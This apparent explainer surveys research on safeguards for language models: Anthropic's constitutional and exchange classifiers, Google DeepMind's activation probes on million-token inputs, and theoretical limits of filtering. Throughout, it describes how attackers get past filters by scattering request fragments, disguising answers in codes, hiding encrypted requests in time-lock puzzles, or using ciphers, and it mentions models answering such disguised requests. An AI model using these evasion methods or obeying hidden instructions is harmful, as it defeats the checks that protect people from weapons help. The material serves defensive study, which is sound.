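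$$[s(\text{party})+s(\text{Friday})]+[s(\text{dentist})+s(\text{Monday})]=[s(\text{party})+s(\text{Monday})]+[s(\text{dentist})+s(\text{Friday})]$$

The two files to block have the same combined total score as the two to pass, so no threshold can separate them. Scoring each file by its highest-scoring word also fails, because any word that gets a file blocked also appears in a harmless file, which the filter would flag too.

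This argument doesn't apply to a classifier that processes the whole input in one pass, although dilution may still keep the classifier from connecting the two words. The instruction to put the pieces together is easier to catch. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained the input classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* to block prompts that try to set up a coded exchange or disguise the answer. But programmers routinely ask models to trace values through a codebase, so a filter can't block every request to assemble something.

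The request to assemble the fragments can also be bland. Fu and colleagues used the same neutral question throughout, with nothing in it for a classifier to flag, and varied only how the model had to combine the fragments. In one version, two fragments each supplied half of the harmful objective. In another, the model had to follow stated links between three fragments, and in the hardest version it had to infer the links.

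### How attackers got past Anthropic's first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built two classifiers to protect a model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. One classifier judged the whole prompt, while the other judged only the answer, updating its score at every token so that the system could stop a harmful answer partway.

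Red-teamers, who try to break a system so that its developers can fix it, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype guarded by classifiers. None of them submitted a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

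*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to put them together and respond. This gets past the prompt classifier. In output obfuscation, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals innocent names, so that the answer classifier doesn't flag it. An attacker can combine the two attacks. Some disguised answers, such as those in a standard text encoding, can be read without the prompt, but others make sense only to someone who knows the code.

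These attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that each split the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the first attack left the model barely better than chance, while the second left it with about half of its advantage over guessing.

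Cunningham and colleagues point out that the gap between the two attacks is more worrying than the average loss, because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less. A more capable model would probably also lose less accuracy, since assembling and encoding text would take up less of its capacity. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt, which is the hardest kind to detect, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy that kind would lose.

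### Judging the answer together with the prompt

To close both gaps, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone. Then, as the main model writes its answer, the classifier judges each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and everything written so far. It stores its computations for the earlier text, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every batch.

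In the household example, the main model combines the three entries, which the filter couldn't do, and writes "surprise party Friday" in its answer. Even a classifier that sees only the answer could catch this. But if the file also contains an instruction to call the party a "dentist appointment", the answer looks innocent unless the classifier also sees the prompt, which contains the code.

Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond, because it tended to reassemble the fragments in ways that resembled the ciphers their input classifiers had learned to block. They used an ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier, with no special training.

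The method may work less well on long inputs, because the classifier has to connect the answer to a code word that may have been defined 100 pages earlier, and dilution may weaken that connection. Cunningham and colleagues don't break down their red-teaming results by input length or type of attack, so it's unclear how well the classifier works on long inputs or how many reconstruction attacks it stops.

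If a request is recognizable as harmful only from the answer, an exchange classifier also can't catch it until the model has written part of that answer. Whether the user receives that part depends on the surrounding software. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, a bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the answer classifier had flagged harmful content, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

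### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the exchange classifier with their own version of the earlier pair of classifiers. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Red-teamers then looked for a single strategy that worked on eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. A language model scored the detail against a checklist.

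| | Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |

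The red-teamers found a vulnerability about once in 53,000 queries against the earlier system and once in 113,000 against the exchange classifier, or 2.1 times as many queries (2.2 in the paper's text). Four attacks worked on all eight questions against the earlier system, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The one such attack against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

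These counts are too small to be strong evidence. If the two systems were equally robust and each query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier's share of the 15 vulnerabilities would be this low or lower about a quarter of the time. Queries also aren't independent, because one skilled person may find several vulnerabilities. The two systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the earlier work found that overall robustness depended mainly on the classifiers, but testing both systems on the same model would have settled the question.

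A second test supports the same conclusion. The team put an exchange classifier that needs less compute in front of an updated one, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the updated classifier. Red-teamers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Pooling the two exchange systems gives seven in 795,000, and the chance of so low a rate if they were no better than the earlier system falls to about 8%. This is still only suggestive, because the team had changed the classifiers, the rewards and half of the questions. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the second system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

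The exchange classifier achieved its better result while refusing about half as many queries on real traffic as the earlier pair, although the team measured each system in its own first week of use, when the traffic may have differed. It needed 50% more compute because a larger model now had to judge the answers as well as the prompts. A later production system, which uses probes on the main model's activations, removed most of that compute.

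All of these tests concern users who want help with weapons. An exchange classifier trained to detect such requests would do little against an outsider's planted instruction to forward invoices, even with access to the entire exchange.

### Assembling the pieces outside the model

An attacker can also assemble the pieces without the model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes mosaic prompts, in which the user asks for harmless components in separate conversations and combines them on his own computer. Its example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Many of the program's functions have legitimate uses, so a filter should allow each of them. A footnote credits Isaac Asimov with a similar idea, in which several robots poison someone by each doing a harmless task.

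The argument depends on the assumptions that the filter judges each conversation alone and that the user knows which components to request and how they fit together. The second assumption limits the danger. For example, a user could spell out any forbidden text by requesting permitted letters, but would already need to know the text to request the right ones. The attack is most useful to someone who understands the overall design and lacks only the skill or patience to make the parts. A novice who needs the design gains much less, unless the model will supply that too.

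Defenders can still monitor for mosaic prompts by connecting one user's conversations, so Glukhov and colleagues recommend user monitoring and access controls. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) measures how much forbidden information a user gains over many answers instead of judging each answer separately. It also describes a defence that sometimes returns an empty answer, with a probability that depends on how much the answer could leak in the worst case. This bounds the expected leak, but only for a limited number of queries, and a tighter bound makes the model less useful.

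### When the filter gets only the answer

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that a filter that receives only the model's answer must block every answer or none, under two assumptions. The first is that the model can apply any reversible code the user specifies, and the user can decode the result. The second is that the filter must treat a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden whenever the user might know the code.

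The proof starts with a filter that permits some answers and forbids others. The user and the model could use a code that pairs a forbidden answer with a permitted one. For example, "happy birthday" could stand for a poison recipe. Since the filter can't determine whether such a code exists, it has to block "happy birthday" too, and the same reasoning applies to every other permitted answer.

This worst-case result rests on strong assumptions. A user who has a table that translates "happy birthday" into a recipe already has the recipe. An attacker who doesn't would need a general method such as encryption, which usually produces gibberish that a filter could block without decoding it. The result also assumes that the model can apply any encoding. The losses on GPQA Diamond suggest that this assumption is too strong, although a model that can run programs comes closer to meeting it.

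The theorem doesn't cover exchange classifiers, which are filters that get the prompt together with the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also leave methods based on a model's internal representations out of their analysis. Mosaic prompts can still defeat exchange classifiers, though.

They also make an argument that does extend to prompts. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A prompt may contain a program, so no filter can always tell whether following the prompt would be harmful. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory and input length, which real systems don't have, and it doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly every program people actually write.

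### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A filter usually has far less computing power than the model behind it, because matching the model's power would double the cost of the service. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker could exploit this difference. Their revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), includes experiments.

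Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve but only by spending a set amount of computation. The standard puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large secret primes. Someone who knows only $r$, $t$ and $n$ has to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and more computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$.

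As a toy example, take $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. The solver has to square ten times. The maker calculates that $2^{10} = 1024$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so it only has to compute $2^4 = 16$ to get the same result as the ten squarings. With real primes hundreds of digits long and $t$ in the billions, a puzzle that takes moments to make takes a long time to solve.

In the construction, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a random string. A language model uses random numbers to choose among possible next words, so the attacker has one write an innocent prompt, say a request for a poem, using this string in place of the random numbers. The receiving model recovers the string from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.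 If a filter runs much faster than the model, it can't solve the puzzle or distinguish this prompt from any other request for a poem.

Hiding a puzzle this way takes space. If $n$ and $r$ are 2,048 bits each and ordinary text can hide two bits per token (an invented but plausible figure), the puzzle alone needs about 2,000 tokens.

The theorem makes three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. The filter must run significantly faster than the model. And the model must look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. This last assumption is the most artificial. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model can exist, but not that any deployed model behaves this way. They defend the assumption by arguing that an outside body such as a regulator can't inspect a company's model, so it would need a filter that works for every possible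 model. That argument is fair for regulators but less relevant to a company that filters the inputs to its own model.

The 2025 paper adds two stronger versions, which hold even for filters far more powerful than the model. They require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or to hold a private key that matches a public one. Either way, the model has to be built to work with the attacker, which is even less realistic for an ordinary commercial model.

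In their experiments, Ball and colleagues used simple ciphers instead of time-lock puzzles. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2 without encryption and 88% with a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. ShieldGemma already missed 79% without encryption, and it missed 92% with the cipher. These results show that small filters can't decode simple ciphers, a weakness that training might fix, unlike the one in the theorem. An operator could also block text that looks encrypted, but the experiments don't show how many harmless prompts that would block.

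A second theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that receive both the prompt and the answer, so it applies to exchange classifiers, even those with more computing power than the model. It assumes that detecting the harm in an answer takes a computation too long for the filter, such as working out the consequences of following a business plan over several years. The theorem doesn't apply when a filter can detect the harm by reading the answer, as it can with plain instructions for making a nerve agent. It also doesn't show that harmful answers too hard for the filter to detect are common.

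Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents these results as true of any filter-based system, which is more than the proofs show. The article describes a later attack that used a cipher to get forbidden requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues describe the same attack as defeating safety training inside those models. If they are right, the attack is weak evidence about separate filters, because the models could decode the requests and still answered them.

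Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, makes a broader claim. In a proof that NIST announced in June 2026, he builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof gives no method for finding the prompts that get through, and he advises continuing to search for them, updating the guardrails and making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. On that view, doubling the number of queries needed to break a system is an improvement, even though the system can still be broken.

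Ball and colleagues conclude that effective filtering needs computing power comparable to the model's and access to its internals. Their theorems show only that filters without these advantages fail against certain attacks on certain models, not that a filter with them would succeed. An exchange classifier gets some of the benefit without access to the internals, because it can run after the main model has done the heavy computation and use the result. To catch a scattered request before the model writes anything, a defender would have to find signs of the assembled request in the activations the model computes during prefill.

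## How can harm be read from the model's own computation during prefill?

During prefill, the model relates the parts of its input to one another before it writes anything, and its activations may reflect connections that a filter reading one window at a time can't detect. An activation probe is a small classifier that a developer trains on these activations. The main model has to compute them anyway, so the only extra work is running the probe.

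### What an activation can contain

In the earlier example, a question on page 3 of a document asks how to make "the compound in appendix B", and the appendix, 90 pages later, names a nerve agent. The main model can connect the two through attention. It computes a "query" vector for the name in the appendix and compares it with a "key" vector for each earlier token. The better the match, the more of that token's information it mixes into the activation at the name. If the question on page 3 matches well, that activation may represent both the nerve agent and the request to make it, which no single window of the text contains together.

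Activations on page 3 can't reflect the later appendix, so evidence of the combined request can only appear from the appendix onwards. In the household file with the hidden party, the request to read out three entries comes in the last line, so the evidence can only appear there or in the answer.

The model may not make the connection during prefill. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give an example of a reconstruction attack in which the model first writes out the hidden question and then answers it, so the assembled question may not exist until decoding begins. Some models also restrict attention to nearby tokens in many of their layers. A copy of Gemma 3 27B's configuration on Hugging Face gives a sliding window of 1,024 tokens for these layers. In this model, information from page 3 has to reach the appendix through the layers without that limit, or in several steps.

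Still, the model can't give the attacker a useful answer unless it links the question to the compound. Any such link must exist somewhere in the model's activations, though perhaps only during decoding, and perhaps not in a form that a simple probe can detect.

A cipher experiment supports the idea that a probe can detect what the model has understood. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on text in five ciphers that the model couldn't read. The probe ranked a harmful text above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers and left the probe unchanged, the figure rose to about 99%, close to the 99.9% for plain text. A probe can therefore barely detect a request that the model can't decode,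 but the model can't carry out that request either. The experiment doesn't show that a model links two facts 90 pages apart before it starts to answer.

### A score for each token

A linear probe gives the token at position $t$ a score

$$s_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

where $x_t$ is the token's activation, $w$ is a vector of learned weights of the same length, and $b$ is a learned constant. A positive score counts as evidence of harm. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the score into a probability. Training sets only $w$ and $b$ and doesn't change the main model.

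Real activations have thousands of entries, but suppose they had three, with $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. A token with the activation $(1.5, -1, 2)$ would score $3 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 4$, a probability of 98%. One with $(-0.5, 1, 2)$ would score $-2$, or 12%.

Developers also have to choose which activations to use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from a single layer halfway through the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead joined the activations from every layer into one long vector, which worked better than using fewer layers. Most probes use the running total that each layer adds to and passes on, but He and colleagues got better results from the separate outputs of a layer's attention or feed-forward step. Which step worked better depended on the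 model and subject.

Probes are hard to train on long inputs because the activations take up so much space. In a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, a million-token input produces about 11 gigabytes of activations per layer at two bytes per number, or about 670 gigabytes across all layers. Kramár and colleagues therefore trained most of their probes on short inputs and looked for an aggregation rule that would still work on long ones.

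### From many scores to one

The simplest rule takes the mean of the scores of all $n$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$$

For a linear probe, the mean of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so a developer can train the probe on a single vector per input. But averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long input. Suppose ten harmful tokens in a row score $+4$, all the others score $-2$, and the threshold is zero. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the mean is $-1.994$, almost the same as for an input with no harmful tokens.

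Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, another paper from Anthropic, proposed an exponential moving average as a remedy. The probe keeps a running value

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0$$

and the input's score is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.5$, each new token counts as much as everything before it, so the last three tokens provide 87.5% of the weight. In the example, $m_t$ climbs to 3.99 by the tenth harmful token, however long the input is.

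An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight. It gives each token a second score, $a_t$, using another learned vector, and computes

$$\frac{\sum_t e^{a_t} s_t}{\sum_t e^{a_t}}$$

A probe may add up the results of several such heads. If $a_t$ is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for harmless ones, each harmful token gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In an input of 1,000 tokens, the ten harmful tokens then have 60% of the total weight, and the score is about $+1.6$. The score falls below zero at about 3,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the harmful tokens have only 13% of the weight, and the score is $-1.2$. The same competition weakens a guardrail's own attention. To offset each tenfold increase in length, the harmful tokens' $a_t$ must be higher by a further 2.3.

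In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless inputs, as dilution would predict. These results contradict their explanation that the probe struggles on long inputs because it raises too many false alarms.

Their MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. Each head $h$ scores every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head:

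$$\sum_h \max_t s_{h,t}$$

With one head, the example scores $+4$ at any length.

The last rule averages the scores over a short window, moves the window along one token at a time and takes the highest average:

$$\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} s_j$$

With $k = 10$, one window contains exactly the ten harmful tokens, so the result is again $+4$.

So three of the rules find the harmful passage at any length, but they differ on harmless text. Suppose a harmless input has 10,000 tokens, and all of them score $-2$ except one, which scores $+6$.

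| Rule | 10 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 10 harmful tokens in 10,000 | One stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.94 | −1.994 | −1.999 |
| Attention, advantage of 5 | +1.6 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | +3.99 | +3.99 | +2 |
| Maximum, one head | +4 | +4 | +6 |
| Highest ten-token mean | +4 | +4 | −1.2 |

The stray token triggers the maximum and the moving average, but it would need a score above 18 to trigger the ten-token mean. False alarms from single tokens become more likely as inputs grow, just as they do with separate chunks.

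The ten-token mean resists stray tokens, but this also makes it less sensitive to very short passages. In the example, it needs at least four harmful tokens close together to trigger, while the other two rules need only one. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a harmful request keeps the scores high for several tokens, but not if the only evidence is the activation at one name in an appendix.

The moving average's false alarm comes mainly from the choice of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.12$, which averages over roughly the last 16 tokens, the stray token raises the average only to about $-1$, while the harmful passage still raises it to $+2.3$. The average here uses raw scores, as does the version Kramár and colleagues tested. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, which limits how far a single token can raise the average. A probability can't exceed 1, so with $\alpha = 0.5$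 one stray token among tokens at 12% can't raise the average above 56%, however high its raw score, and wouldn't cross a threshold of 60%.

Kramár and colleagues focused on a probe that combines the rolling window with attention. It takes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens instead of a plain one. Because the weight is shared among only ten tokens, a long input no longer dilutes the signal, but the probe may lose some of its protection against stray tokens. If the stray token above also had an attention advantage of 5, its window would score $+5.5$. The design therefore depends on the probe learning to give such tokens little weight.

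### What several heads can do

Separate heads can pick out different tokens, which a single score per token doesn't allow. In the four household files, the filter has to block "party" with "Friday" and "dentist" with "Monday", but pass the other two pairings. Suppose one MultiMax head gives 1 to "party" and "Monday", a second gives 1 to "dentist" and "Friday", and both give 0 to everything else. The two files to block then score 2 and the other two score 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

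But these heads only detect that the words occur somewhere in the file. A file that mentions a party on Monday and a delivery on Friday would also score 2, and a long file is more likely to contain such a pair by chance. To avoid this, the probe needs an activation that reflects the link between the event and its day.

Evidence from another task, detecting false statements in model answers, suggests that taking maxima becomes more useful as texts grow. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a detector on Mistral-Nemo that takes the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens beat one that takes the mean by 8.1 points with answers of up to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points with up to 1,024. These texts are still short. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares four aggregation rules for safety probes, also on short sequences of at most 1,536 tokens, which limits how much a signal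 can be diluted.

### Words that sound dangerous

Some stray high scores come from words that appear in both harmful and harmless text. A toxicologist's question, for example, may contain the same chemical names as a request for a weapon. He and colleagues argue that a probe learns to react to such words when it is trained with a rule dominated by a few high scores. They instead train on the average of the $K$ highest-scoring windows, with $K = 8$ and windows of 16 tokens. This average must be high for a harmful exchange, which requires several high-scoring windows, and low for a harmless one. On harmless exchanges, they also penalise uneven scores among these windows to discourage isolated spikes.

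One short passage can meet the eight-window requirement, because a new window starts at every token and the windows overlap. In the worked example, seven windows contain all ten harmful tokens and score 1.75 each, and the next best scores 1.375, so the eight average $+1.7$. A single stray token gives an average of $-1.5$. The rule therefore mostly filters out isolated words, and a harmless paragraph full of technical terms could still be flagged. He et al. report that their probe still does worse on long professional conversations of this kind.

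### Training with one label per exchange

To train a probe that scores every token, developers would ideally have a label for every token. They usually have only one label for a whole exchange, which marks it as harmful or harmless without identifying the harmful part. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with this in two steps.

They first smooth the scores by replacing each one with the mean of the last 16, written $\bar z_t$, so an exchange counts as harmful only if the scores of several consecutive tokens indicate harm. When the probe is in use, they replace this mean with a moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

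The second step is to define the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss at each position is the cross-entropy $\ell$, which equals $-\log p$ for a harmful exchange and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, where $p = \sigma(\bar z_t)$ is the predicted probability of harm. A plain average over positions causes a problem when a harmful and a harmless conversation start the same way. Suppose both open with a harmless question about how nerve agents affect the body, and then one turns to making them while the other turns to treating victims. The shared opening is labelled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other, so the loss at each of its positions, averaged over the two conversations, is smallest at $p = 0.5$. The probe therefore learns to assign a harmless question a 50% probability of harm.

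A probe that can stop an answer partway needs to give the opening a low score and raise it only when the harm appears. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the positions by their own scores:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Take a harmful exchange with 90 positions scoring $-2$ followed by 10 scoring $+4$. A plain average gives a loss of 1.92, nearly all of it from the harmless opening. The weighting gives the opening only 2% of the total weight, which reduces the loss to 0.06. The loss is low because the probe gives the harmful part high scores, even though it scores the opening as harmless.

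The same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms. If a harmless exchange has 99 positions that score $-2$ and one that scores $+4$, the plain loss is 0.17 and the weighted loss is 3.25, about 20 times as high. That suits a system in which a single flag can cut off an answer. Weighting by the absolute size of the score wouldn't work, because a strongly negative score on the opening of a harmful exchange would get a large weight and a large penalty.

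These weights also depend on the number of tokens, as in an attention probe. With 10 positions at $+4$ and 9,990 at $-2$, the harmless positions would get 71% of the weight, and training would again push their scores up. A wider gap between the scores or a smaller $\tau$ reduces this effect, but the loss protects against it less on long training inputs than on short ones. In tests by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, smoothing and weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and combining them reduced it most.

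### Sharing work between the model and its monitor

Probes are one way to reuse the main model's computation. The earlier Anthropic project by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several designs for detecting requests about biological weapons. All of them judged the prompt alone, where the team saw the largest potential savings because input tokens make up most of the tokens that a service processes. The team trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and compared them with separate classifiers of different sizes from the same model family.

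Besides the mean and moving-average probes, the team tried a suffix probe, which adds a question after the user's text asking whether it contains harmful biological information, then scores only the last token. The question can lead the main model to gather the relevant information in one place, which might help detect a harmful request split into pieces, though the team didn't test that separately. The moving-average and suffix probes performed about equally well, between separate classifiers that would add 2% and 9% to the main model's computation. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier tested, which adds 0.6%.

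Another design reuses all but the last layer of the main model and trains a copy of that last layer to classify the input. It performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% overhead. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The copy no longer has to help prepare an answer for the user. The original layer is unchanged, so the classifier can't make the model's answers worse.

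According to the paper, a moving-average probe adds 0.1% to computation, a suffix probe adds 3% and one retrained layer adds 4.25%. The figures for the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps details of its models confidential. The team also used its detectors as a first check that passes suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier. This cut computation more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

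The attack prompts came partly from people who had tried to break other classifiers on other models and did not know about these detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating. A prompt that changes the model's internal computation could both get the model to comply and cause the probe to miss the attack, whereas a separate classifier has its own activations.

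### The cost per token

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per number. With $L$ layers of width $d$, a probe on all layers needs $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B, for which they assume 46 layers of width 4,096:

$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

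A small external classifier, Gemma 3 4B, has about 4 billion parameters and needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token. By this estimate, the probe needs about 21,000 times fewer operations.

However, the assumed dimensions are wrong. The configuration on Hugging Face gives Gemma 3 27B 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which raises the probe's computation to about 667,000 operations per token. The assumed 46 layers match the older Gemma 2 27B, but the assumed width matches neither model, since a copy of Gemma 2 27B's configuration on Hugging Face gives 4,608. Even so, the probe needs about 12,000 times less computation than the small classifier, so it could score a 10,000-token prompt with fewer operations than the classifier uses on one token.

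The estimate for the classifier also leaves out the part of its attention compute that grows with input length, so the true ratio is higher on long inputs. But the comparison doesn't include the engineering needed to move activations from a production system to the probe.

More elaborate aggregation adds little. An attention probe may seem to need the scores of all earlier tokens whenever a new one arrives, but Kramár and colleagues show that it only has to keep the current weighted average $A$ and the total weight $Z$ for each head. If the next token has weight $u = e^{a}$ and score $s$, the new average is

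$$A' = A + \frac{u}{Z+u}\,(s-A)$$

After 990 harmless tokens of weight 1, for example, the average is $A = -2$ and the total weight is $Z = 990$. One harmful token with weight 148 and score $+4$ raises the average to about $-1.2$. Once the probe has updated $A$ and $Z$, it can discard the token's activation, so its memory use doesn't grow with the input. The rolling window only needs its last few scores and the highest average so far.

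### When the verdict arrives, and who can get it

A probe on the input can classify it at the end of prefill, before the user receives any of the answer. The moving-average probe adds almost no delay. A suffix probe and a retrained layer take slightly longer because the main model has to process the added question.

Servers often skip part of prefill. If many requests start with the same document, a server may store and reuse the keys and values it computed for that document, a technique described in *PrefixBench-H100* (2026). The model then doesn't recompute the document's activations, so a probe can't score them. An operator could solve this by storing the probe's running totals with the document. The totals would remain valid whatever question follows, because later tokens can't change earlier activations.

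A verdict at the end of prefill comes too early if the model pieces the request together only while writing its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore run their probe throughout the answer as well. *AERIC* (2026) also monitors activations during decoding, aiming to stop an answer before the harmful part appears on the screen. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts right after the first decoding step whether the model will produce something harmful. Its training labels describe the finished answer rather than the prompt, so a harmful prompt that the model is about to refuse should count as safe. This could reduce false alarms, but it would also hide failed attempts that an operator might want to know about.

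All of these methods require access to the model's activations. Companies that run their own models have this access, as does anyone who runs an open model on their own machines. A business that uses a model through an outside provider's API normally gets only text, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or use a separate classifier. A probe is also tied to the model whose activations it was trained on. The cipher experiment shows that a probe can still work after some fine-tuning, but a new model with a different width needs a new probe.

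## How well do probes work on long inputs, and what do they cost?

An activation probe takes almost no compute to run, but developers usually train probes on short inputs. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such probes still work on inputs of close to a million tokens, using them to monitor Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because a security engineer looking for a flaw in her own code asks much the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

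### A request inside a million tokens of code

The team trained its main probes on about 3,200 prompts and conversations, none of them long. To build the long tests, it asked Gemini to name GitHub repositories related to a short request, kept those with permissive licences, and added their code until the prompt nearly filled the context window. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, a harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

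The team also prompted three Gemini models to classify the same inputs. It set each probe's threshold on short prompts, penalizing false alarms heavily, and did not adjust the threshold for long inputs. The figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
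| Moving-average probe | 1.7 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 55.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The mean and attention probes missed only 14% and 10% of short attacks, so input length, rather than poor training, explains their failures on long ones. The moving-average and MultiMax probes instead flag too many long harmless inputs, because a few high scores anywhere in the input can trigger them, and a million tokens of ordinary code produce plenty of high scores. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

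The rolling-means probe, which averages scores over windows of ten tokens, avoided both failures. Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments. It missed half as many long attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the difference may be due to chance. The counts were probably 7 misses for the probe and 14 for Flash out of 231 long attacks, since nearly all the reported rates for these attacks match whole numbers out of 231.

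The 3.0% may also understate the difficulty of long inputs. Both the probe and Flash missed 8.6% of the short attacks, a higher share than of the long ones. Adding a million tokens of code shouldn't make a harmful request easier to find. The long attacks came from a different set of requests, which were probably more blatant.

The paper combines the error rates on nine test sets into one weighted figure. Flash has the lowest error at 2.04%, against 2.64% for the selected probe, although the text claims that one variant of the probe beats all the language models. The paper states a weight of 5 for missed attacks, but its figures match a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe. The probe therefore comes fairly close to Flash overall, and does about as well on long inputs, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

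### Training on long inputs

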